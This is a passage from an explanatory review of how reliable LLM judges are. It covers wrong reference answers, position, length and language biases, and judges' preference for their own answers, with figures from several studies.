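Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The judges graded their own answers as well as other models' answers, so some of the low scores on failed questions may come from judges favouring their own wrong answers. The graders also used the same references that the judges later received, and were told to treat them as correct even if they found an error. A mistake in a reference would therefore bias the grader and the judge in the same direction. Small mistakes do exist, such as a printed reference that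 uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000, although the final answer is 34.53% either way.

All five judges are old models, and a current model would fail far fewer of these questions. That makes the problem rarer, but it may be just as bad on the questions a model still fails.

### Wrong reference answers

MT-Bench came with reference answers that GPT-4 had written for its mathematics and reasoning questions. When Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40, they found 15 that were wrong or that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula in the reference is right:

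area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|.

With these corners the sum is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6, so the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote +3 for the first −3, got an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that followed GPT-4's solution as its reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

To measure the effect of wrong references, the researchers edited the human references to make them incorrect while keeping their style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 when they were given the human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. When the references were GPT-4o answers that human graders had marked correct, agreement was 0.61. So a reference's correctness matters much more than whether a person wrote it. A developer can save work by having a model draft the references, as long as someone competent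 checks them.

### Why good solvers tend to be good judges

Chen and colleagues measured how accurately 11 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families solved problems and judged answers. Each model judged, without a chain of thought, its own answers against those of seven other models. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), 0.708 on 1,000 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 0.899 on the programming exercises of MBPP+.

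A correlation of 1 would mean that the models lie exactly on a rising straight line. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with solving accuracy accounts for 63%, 50% and 81% of the variation in judging accuracy. The link is strong, but the sample has only 11 models, and there is room for exceptions. On MATH500, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B judged 82.7% of pairs correctly, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B judged only 73.8% correctly.

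These figures can help a developer choose between judges, but they reveal very little about whether a judge can grade a question that it has failed. One answer in every pair is the judge's own, so the correlation could arise without any checking. Suppose that a judge always chooses its own answer, that it solves 80% of the questions, that its rival solves 50%, and that their errors are independent. The judge alone is right on 40% of questions and the rival alone on 10%. Only these pairs count, so the judge's accuracy is 40/50, or 80%. A judge that solves half the questions and also always chooses its own answer would have an accuracy of 50%. The better solver has the higher judging accuracy, though both judges are wrong on every pair where their own answer is wrong. Real judges do look at the other answer, but Chen and colleagues found that the stronger models tended to be more likely than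 the weaker ones to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

Zhou and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because most of the answers each judge graded came from other models. They still found that better solvers were generally better judges, but the relationship depended on how hard the problems were. On easy problems, weaker solvers judged about as well as stronger ones. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, the relationship was nonlinear, which Zhou and colleagues call "threshold-limited". Replacing a judge with a better solver is therefore most likely to help on problems of medium difficulty.

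### When the reference contradicts the judge

A reference can only help if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told the judge to grade each answer against the reference. For the question about the 2006 World Cup, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, another person's name from the same dataset. The judge then had to accept an answer naming Joyce John II and reject one naming Buffon.

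The researchers tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. These are the results on 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the false reference was of the same type as the true one:

| Judge | Accuracy with true reference | Accuracy with false reference | Accepts the answer that matches the false reference | Accepts the true answer despite the false reference |
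|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.3% | 26.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 50.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 7.4% |

Accuracy here means following the reference, whether or not it is true. When the reference was false, GPT-4o mostly rejected both the answers that matched it and the true answers, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and the facts. It therefore did not simply replace the reference with its own knowledge, which would have led it to accept the true answers.

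GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, largely avoided the problem. So did the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which fell only from 98.7% to 91.5%. Size didn't explain the difference, as some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Even GPT-5 had trouble with absurd references. When the researchers replaced the correct answer in the reference with one of a different type, such as "Paris" for the goalkeeper, GPT-5 still accepted 41.5% of the true answers, although they didn't match the reference.

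Several results suggest that the conflict comes from what the judge learned in training. On questions where a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, the researchers used the judge's answer as the replacement reference, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Judges followed a false reference less often when it named someone famous, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named someone obscure. They followed it more often when the question was about a fact that changes quickly. So a judge seems most likely to follow a reference where it has little knowledge, which is also where it most needs one.

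Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced the drop on NQ-Open from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking for a chain of thought increased the drop slightly, to 40.3 points, and with absurd references increased it from 49.0 to 66.8. The researchers read 100 chains of thought from cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge instead of the reference. However, the models trained to reason were among those that followed the reference most closely, so reasoning doesn't always hurt.

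Whether a judge should override a reference depends on why they disagree. If the reference records something that happened after the judge's training, the judge should follow it. If the reference is wrong, a judge that overrides it may give the right verdict. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference that swapped the definitions of two financial products, it identified the mistake and graded the answer correctly. Answer keys contain errors, and a judge that always follows them will reproduce those errors. A sensible compromise is to have the judge grade by the reference and separately flag any reference it judges to be wrong, so that a person can check it.

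### When a reference is enough

Even a very small judge can do well when the reference is correct and the question has only one right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to hard mathematics problems and compared their verdicts with those of a rule-based checker. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which, like κ, corrects for chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. Qwen3-1.7B, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with a reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without a reference came from accepting wrong answers, the kind of error a reference is most likely to prevent.

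The questions in these tests are unusually well suited to grading against a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only the science and general-knowledge questions specific enough to have a single answer, which removed more than half of them. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

Answers drawn from documents are harder to grade because they can be partly right. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 such answers against reference answers, with half marks for partial answers. Only 27 models agreed with human graders at least about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Larger models did not always agree better here either. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had a κ of 0.81, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, had 0.79.

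A reference answer helps least when many different answers are correct. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. Comparing the answer with a reference graph could take a lot of work, and a mismatch would not show that the answer is wrong, because many other graphs also contain loops. The judge only needs to find a loop in the graph it was given. Two correct programs may also share almost no code, so running tests is a better check than comparing a program with a reference solution.

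## What other than correctness sways the verdict?

The order of the answers, their length, their language and stray text after the final line can change a judge's verdict. The effect of order is the best documented. Swapping the two answers changes between a sixth and a half of small judges' verdicts, but far fewer of the strongest judges' verdicts. These influences usually distort a ranking of models over many questions only slightly, but any of them can determine the verdict on a single question.

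### Identical input

A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Developers usually run judges at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested this by sending each comparison to four judges ten times through one cloud service. The comparisons came from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, two sets of mostly open-ended user requests.

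The flip rate in this study is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If seven runs favour one answer and three favour the other, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 47%. On Arena-Hard, the average flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet's rate was 9.7%.

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, presumably the close ones, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Ayyagari didn't establish why the verdicts varied, but rounding is one possible cause. A cloud service processes many requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers, and the tiny rounding difference that results may change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

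### Order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated the effect of answer order from this kind of noise. They ran four small open models on their own hardware. They first repeated 100 JudgeBench pairs in the same order, which changed no verdicts, and then swapped the answers.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by swapping 100 pairs | Flip rate on 534 JudgeBench pairs | Flip rate on 1,802 MT-Bench pairs |
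|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47 | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 40.3% | 19.2% |

On JudgeBench, the judges' first verdicts were right on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict didn't flip and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. When a verdict flips, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so we would expect the first to be right about half the time.

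A judge's internal activations partly predict whether it will change its verdict when the two answers are swapped. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the judge's first verdict. Given one pair of answers whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier told them apart 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing gives 50%. Using the judge's stated confidence, verdict probabilities and choice, together with the answers' lengths, gave 78% and 51%.

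Nandakishore found that Qwen3-8B without reasoning changed its verdict on 22% of items across five benchmarks when the order of the two answers was swapped. A reward model of the same size flipped on only 0.2% of items, because it scores each answer separately and order plays no part. Strong judges that read both answers together can also be consistent. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a flip rate of 2.6% on JudgeBench.

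A judge can have a high flip rate without leaning towards one position. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, 25 of the 30 flips favoured the answer shown first and 5 favoured the second. The answer shown first therefore won 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%, which is a lean of 10 percentage points from an even split. If the flips had divided 15 and 15, the lean would have been zero.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this lean for 21 judges on MT-Bench. It was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Newer models did not always lean less. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a lean of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B also scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, so repeating a question with the answers in the same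 order would not have revealed their bias.

The direction of position bias also varies, even for a single model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 cases and chose whichever came first in only one. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found a position bias of just 4.1 points for Haiku 4.5. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's position bias on the task at hand, and can't correct for it with a published figure.

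### Length

Early studies often reported that judges preferred long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers; the largest among their 21 judges was 0.01. However, an overall correlation can miss a bias that favours long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

Nandakishore's results suggest that small judges still have some bias toward longer answers. The shorter answer is better in slightly more than half of the pairs on all of the benchmarks, but Qwen3-8B chose the longer one in 55.9% of all pairs. It also chose the longer answer in 34.2% of the pairs where the shorter one was better. Assuming the longer answer was better in 46% of pairs, roughly the rate on these benchmarks, the judge was right about 81% of the time when the longer answer was better and 66% of the time when the shorter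 one was.

This comparison doesn't isolate length, because the two groups contain different questions. RM-Bench avoids this problem by varying the style of answers to the same question. Small judges scored much lower on its hard pairs, where the worse answer is the more elaborate one.

On open-ended requests, length can also change which model a judge ranks higher. All three of Ayyagari's judges with AlpacaEval 2 results ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter on average. When Ayyagari kept only prompts where a model's answer was close in length to a fixed baseline answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus. But longer answers may be more useful, so some of the original preference for Qwen could have been justified.

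### Language and fluency

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of language in *Fairness or Fluency?* using 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. They paired the correct option with a wrong one, showed one in English and the other in another language, and told the judge to ignore the language. Then they switched which option was in English. If a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 75% when it is in French, its preference for English is 10 percentage points. They also swapped the order of the answers, except with GPT-5.1, where this would have cost too much.

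Most of the seven judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, nearly always favoured the answer in the language of the question.

Judges also had trouble when both answers were in the same language. Their accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than chance. The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business.

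One possible explanation is fluency, in the sense of how predictable the judge finds the text. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Judges did tend to choose the answer with the lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4 when M-Prometheus-14B compared Chinese and English answers. Squaring it shows that perplexity accounts for roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. Language made a difference beyond perplexity, especially for Yoruba. Most of these judges had to answer at once with a "1" or a "2", so the results may not hold for judges that reason first. (Low perplexity may also help to explain why a judge likes answers that resemble its own, which is a separate question.)

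### Repetition after the final answer

Some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating the last sentence or inventing a new question and answering it. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) called this "echo" and tested its effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They took 500 pairs of echo-free answers to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and appended the question and answer three more times to one answer in each pair.

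o3 chose answer A in 65% of cases without an echo, 29% with an echo on A, and 81% with an echo on B. The repetition did not change the arguments, so it should not have affected a verdict about correctness.

The effect was much weaker among 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, where moving the echo from B to A lowered A's share by 7 points instead of 52. The 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 6, so there may be no effect on such pairs, or a moderate one.

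### The stronger model's answer

The answering model's capability may also sway a judge, even though the prompt doesn't name the model. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three sets of mathematics problems. Eight open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solved the problems and also acted as judges. Each judge read two worked solutions, in both orders, and decided whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was correct.

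In one problem, Mr. Ruther sells 3/5 of his land and has 12.8 hectares left. One solution wrongly treats the 12.8 hectares as the 3/5 he sold. The other correctly divides 12.8 by 2/5, the fraction he kept, and gets 32. When exactly one solution was correct, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict in 66–78% of cases, depending on the problem set.

The researchers then tried to predict a judge's accuracy on each pair of models. For the four largest judges, a linear formula using only the problem-solving accuracy of the judge and the two candidates explained 85–93% of the variation. Much of this is unsurprising, because strong candidates often both get the answer right, and the large judges recognised these cases more than 95% of the time.

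When exactly one solution was correct, the judge's accuracy fell as the correct model got weaker relative to its rival. On the hardest problem set, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict in 94.6% of the 1,655 cases where Qwen 2.5 14B was right and the much weaker Gemma 2 2B was wrong. On a set of school problems, it gave the right verdict in 15% of the 20 cases where Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong. The second sample is tiny, but the pattern held across model pairs.

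Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and so mislead the judge. The judge may also make the same mathematical mistakes as the stronger candidate. If Qwen 2.5 14B can't solve a problem, Llama 3.1 70B may well fail on it too, and judges do badly on questions they can't solve.

To test whether writing style sways a judge, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict its verdict from the solutions' text. Some used word frequencies. Others used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, so they had no access to the numbers or the argument. Both kinds predicted roughly 70–75% of verdicts. Always guessing "both correct" would have matched 50–55% of each large judge's verdicts, and the classifiers improved on that by 15 to 26 points. Not all of this gain is due to style, because a solution's wording can also reflect how hard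 the problem is, which affects whether both solutions are correct.

The 2024 version of *From Calculation to Adjudication* used older models and made the judge pick one of the two solutions. In a more direct test, the researchers swapped the two solutions' final answers and left the reasoning in place. Four judges kept their original verdict in 71–79% of cases. This shows that the judges gave more weight to the working than to the final answer, but good working is a legitimate reason to prefer a solution. When the researchers instead replaced every number with an "X", the judges kept their verdict in 45–63% of cases, although they could no longer check any arithmetic. They could still follow the method, so this test doesn't fully separate style from reasoning either.

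### Rankings from biased verdicts

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, so correctness could not decide between them. If judges settle such pairs by appearance, a ranking built from their verdicts might measure appearance as well as correctness.

Remeli and Hardt tested this on five benchmarks with known answers. On each benchmark, they ranked between 10 and 27 models by true accuracy, then ranked them again using pairwise verdicts from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which judged without the answer key. They computed the second ranking by fitting a strength for each model to the verdicts, using the same formula that turns reward models' scores into probabilities.

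On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 and differed on the order of only 6–9% of the 66 pairs formed by the 12 models. The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, and the judge itself answered only 4.9% of them correctly. On SimpleQA, the rankings differed on 20% of pairs, compared with 38% when the same judge graded each answer separately.

The researchers also adjusted the rankings for length, headings, bold text and lists, and for whether the judge and the answering model came from the same family, but this made little difference. Even a ranking based only on answer pairs that were both right or both wrong followed true accuracy fairly well, disagreeing on about 16% of model pairs. This is partly because models that repeat themselves also tend to make more mistakes, so a judge that penalises repetition tends to favour the more accurate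 model.

This is a good answer to the claim that biased judges are useless, at least for ranking models on questions with definite answers. It may not hold if developers train a model specifically to win comparisons, which Remeli and Hardt didn't test. They also left out models whose accuracies were within one point of each other, but including them on one benchmark weakened the agreement only slightly. Closely matched models are hard to rank anyway. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models on Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found that six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate statistically, mainly because the benchmark has only 500 prompts.

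### Single verdicts

A ranking of models can be accurate despite many bad verdicts, because some influences cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose that the order of the answers alone decides 200 of 1,000 comparisons between models A and B, and that each model's answer is equally likely to come first. A will win about 100 of those 200, typically give or take 7, so the effect on its overall share of wins is usually less than one percentage point. But someone who needs to know which of two answers is correct has only one comparison, so an error caused by order can't cancel out.

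Ayyagari's repeated runs show the same contrast in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its mind on one comparison in eight, yet its top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. (Noisier judges can disturb a ranking. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed between at least half of the pairs of runs.)

Favouring the stronger model doesn't cancel out, but it pushes the ranking in the right direction. For example, a strong model might give the only correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and a weak model in the other 20. A judge that is right in 95% of the first group and 15% of the second will choose the strong model 76 + 17 = 93 times. It ranks the models correctly and has an overall accuracy of 79%, but it rejects 17 of the weak model's 20 correct answers.

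Stephan and colleagues also found that judges were better at ranking models than at choosing answers. The large judges consistently identified the better of two models, and even most of the small ones did so in over 90% of cases. But using Llama 3.1 70B to choose an answer to each problem improved accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points over the better model alone.

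## Does a judge prefer its own answer when that answer is wrong?

A judge often prefers its own wrong answer, and may do so in most cases even when the alternative is another model's correct answer. But it is also fairly likely to choose a third model's wrong answer to the same question, so most of the effect seems to come from poor judging on questions the judge can't solve. Some models, especially larger ones, favour their own wrong answers more than this explains.

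### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

A judge may usually choose its own answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. Chen and colleagues found that on the MATH500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over that of the much weaker Mistral-7B 86% of the time, but over GPT-4o's only 16% of the time. Most of this difference is probably due to how good the opponents are.

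To tell whether a judge is biased towards its own answers, we need to know which answer is correct. Self-preference, where the judge chooses its own answer, is legitimate when only that answer is correct and harmful when only the other one is.

Chen and colleagues measured both with the same 11 judges, seven opponents and three tests as in their comparison of solving with judging. The tests were MATH500, MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming). The judges had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the opponents ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The prompt called the models that wrote the two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and the judge replied with a single token for A, B or a tie. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. If it chose an answer in one order and declared a tie in the other, the chosen answer won. If it chose a different answer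 in each order, the pair counted as a tie.

Their measure of harmful self-preference uses only the pairs in which the judge's answer is wrong and the opponent's is correct. It is the share of those pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer. Imagine a strong judge with these results on 100 pairs:

| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Judge chooses its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's | 90 | 87 |
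| Only the opponent's | 10 | 8 |

The harmful rate is 8/10, or 80%, even though 87 of the 95 times the judge chose its own answer (92%) were legitimate. A judge can therefore be right nearly every time it chooses its own answer and still be very unlikely to give up a wrong one. Because ties don't count as harmful, a judge could also have a low harmful rate without ever choosing the correct answer.

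Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 86% on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. But when it chose its own answer, the choice was legitimate 97% of the time on MATH500 and about 85% of the time on the other two tasks.

These harmful rates are averages over the opponents, and the rate varies widely between them. On MATH500 it was 100% against five of the seven opponents, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. On MMLU it was 100% against the smallest Llama and 21% against GPT-4o. Each opponent counts equally in the average, but some of the 100% figures may be based on very few pairs, because weak opponents seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails. For example, if a judge chose its own wrong answer in 2 of 2 pairs against one opponent and 10 of 20 against another, the average rate would be 75%, although it did so in only 12 of 22 pairs (55%).

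The differences between opponents also suggest that a judge that seems to prefer its own answer may instead prefer the stronger model's answer. Stephan and colleagues found that judges favour the stronger model's answer even when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B is stronger than the tiny Llama model, so when it chooses its own answer over Llama's, the choice might have little to do with having written the answer itself.

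More capable judges tended to show more harmful self-preference, though the increase varied by model family and task. It rose on all three tasks between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, including from 58% to 86% on MATH500. Between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 30% to 73% on MMLU but hardly changed on the other two tasks. However, stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer chances to prefer a wrong answer of their own.

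### Reasoning before the verdict

In the tests so far, the judges had to answer at once. Chen and colleagues also let five of them write a chain of thought first, and then tested five reasoning models of the same families and similar sizes, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its model R1. These are some of the harmful rates:

| Judge | Task | Immediate verdict | Chain of thought | Reasoning model |
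|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 73% | 69% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MBPP+ | 50% | 30% | 5% |

A chain of thought lowered the average rate for every judge on every task, though the drop was usually smaller on the knowledge questions. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps a judge more with puzzles than with facts it doesn't know.

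The last column is harder to interpret because the reasoning models judged their own answers, not those of the original models, so both the judge and the mistakes changed. Only the comparison between verdicts given immediately and verdicts given after a chain of thought isolates the effect of reasoning.

### The control with another model's wrong answer

A judge that can't solve a question may not recognise the correct answer, and will then choose a wrong one fairly often, no matter which model wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this uncertainty was wrongly counted as self-preference in earlier studies. They test this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model.

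Suppose a judge is asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10 and answers 20, when the correct answer is 19. It then compares its answer with a correct one and gives its own a probability of 0.54, which looks like self-preference. To check, the researchers find a third model that also got the problem wrong, with an answer of 21, say, and show the judge that answer next to the same correct one. If the judge also gives the 21 a probability of 0.54, it made no difference that the 20 was its own. If it gives the 21 a probability of only 0.34, it has favoured its own mistake by 20 percentage points.

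The quantity they measure is therefore

excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer),

where the correct answer is the same in both comparisons and each probability is an average over the two orders. If several other models failed the question, the researchers average over their answers too. They then use a paired t-test to check whether the average excess over all the questions is greater than zero.

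### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg and colleagues also show why a judge's overall preference for itself can be misleading. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one. Let r be the average probability it gives its own answer on those questions, and u the average probability it gives its own answer on the rest. The judge's overall bias is the average probability it gives its own answers, minus a. This works out as

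bias = (1 − a)u − a(1 − r).

The first term, unearned credit, is the support the judge gives its own answers when they are worse. The second, unrecognised merit, is the support it fails to give them when they are better.

Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, with r = 0.85 and u = 0.40. Unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 and unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the bias is 0.07. If the judge recognises fewer of its better answers, so that r falls to 0.70, unrecognised merit doubles to 0.18 and the bias becomes −0.02. The judge now seems to slightly favour the other answer, although it supports its own worse answers as often as before. The control therefore uses only questions where the judge's answer is the worse one.

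### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They used 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table gives some of their results, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Judge | Task | Own wrong or worse answer | Another model's | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
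| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is an average probability, while the 86% from Chen and colleagues is a share of verdicts, so we can't subtract one from the other. The 54.1% is also based on only 20 examples, because the model makes so few mistakes on MATH500.

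The paper's main conclusion is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The introduction and conclusion make clear that the control removes this 89.6% and leaves 10.4%. The abstract is confusing because it describes the 51% of examples that keep their statistical significance as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which could mean that those examples contain nearly all of the effect.

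The results table supports the claim about significance. The excess is still significant at the 5% level in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset (52%), when chance alone would produce about three. It is zero or negative in 21 combinations (39%), slightly below the 44% given in the introduction.

The 89.6% appears to be a plain average of the percentage reductions in the table, excluding the summarisation tests. It doesn't mean that nine-tenths of every judge's self-preference is an illusion. Judges that supported other models' wrong answers more than their own count as reductions of over 100% (167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU). In the 28 combinations where the excess is still significant after the control, the average reduction is about 75%. Selecting only significant results makes the remaining preference look somewhat larger, since small remainders are less likely to be significant.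 A typical judge in these tests therefore shows little or no preference for its own mistakes, while a few large judges show a substantial one.

The control works only if the substitute is about as bad as the answer it replaces. This is a reasonable assumption in mathematics, but less so for summaries, where two summaries can both be worse than a third and still differ a lot in quality. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's own, so the −22.8 in the table isn't good evidence that GPT-4 undervalues its writing.

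The remaining excess could also arise without self-preference, if a judge solves the problem again, repeats its old mistake, and chooses its own answer because it matches the new working. Another model's wrong answer would usually not match. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the excess was still 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. For the other eight judges it was zero or negative. Something besides the final answer must therefore have influenced those three judges, perhaps the style, which the next section covers.

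The researchers also compared how undecided each judge was, using binary entropy, which is 1 when the judge gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and about 0.47 when it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Judges that were undecided about their own wrong answers were usually also undecided about other models' wrong answers (correlation 0.85). This fits the idea that many of these verdicts are close to guesses.

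### Reasoning under the control

Roytburg and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent evidence that a chain of thought reduces self-preference once the control is in place. They tested the same five judges that Chen and colleagues had used. These are the averages of their results for the five:

| Task | Excess with an immediate verdict (points) | Excess with a chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|
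| MATH500 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 4.8 | 2.1 |

On MATH500, the excess for Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. A judge that reasons can repeat its mistake, which might explain the rise, but the paper doesn't test this.

The paper's text also describes a rise on MMLU. With reasoning, four of the five judges did give their own wrong answers a higher probability there, but their support for other models' wrong answers rose by more. The excess therefore fell for these four, and it fell for the fifth as well. Reasoning made the four judges more likely to choose a wrong answer in general, but less likely to favour their own.

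The tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of examples (887 against 145 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU), so some of these changes may come from differences in the questions rather than from the reasoning. The results give good reason to doubt that a chain of thought reliably removes self-preference, but they don't show that it has no effect.

### Measuring the bias without an answer key

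Many of the questions used to test judges have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses three other models as "gold" judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The paper's DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chooses its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judges choose that answer. This is the overall bias from the formula above, with the gold judges deciding which answer is better.

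When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers to general user requests with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own in 52.3% of cases. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases, so Qwen's DBG score, the difference between the two rates, was −2.2 points. Using Llama's judgements as the baseline instead would make Qwen look slightly biased towards its own answers, because Llama preferred them in 50.0% of cases.

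The gold judges' verdicts are only a proxy for the truth. On 100 requests, the gold judges and human graders agreed about the better answer 74% of the time, although both groups gave the same model a similar share of wins (66% and 63%). Scores of two or three points are therefore hard to interpret.

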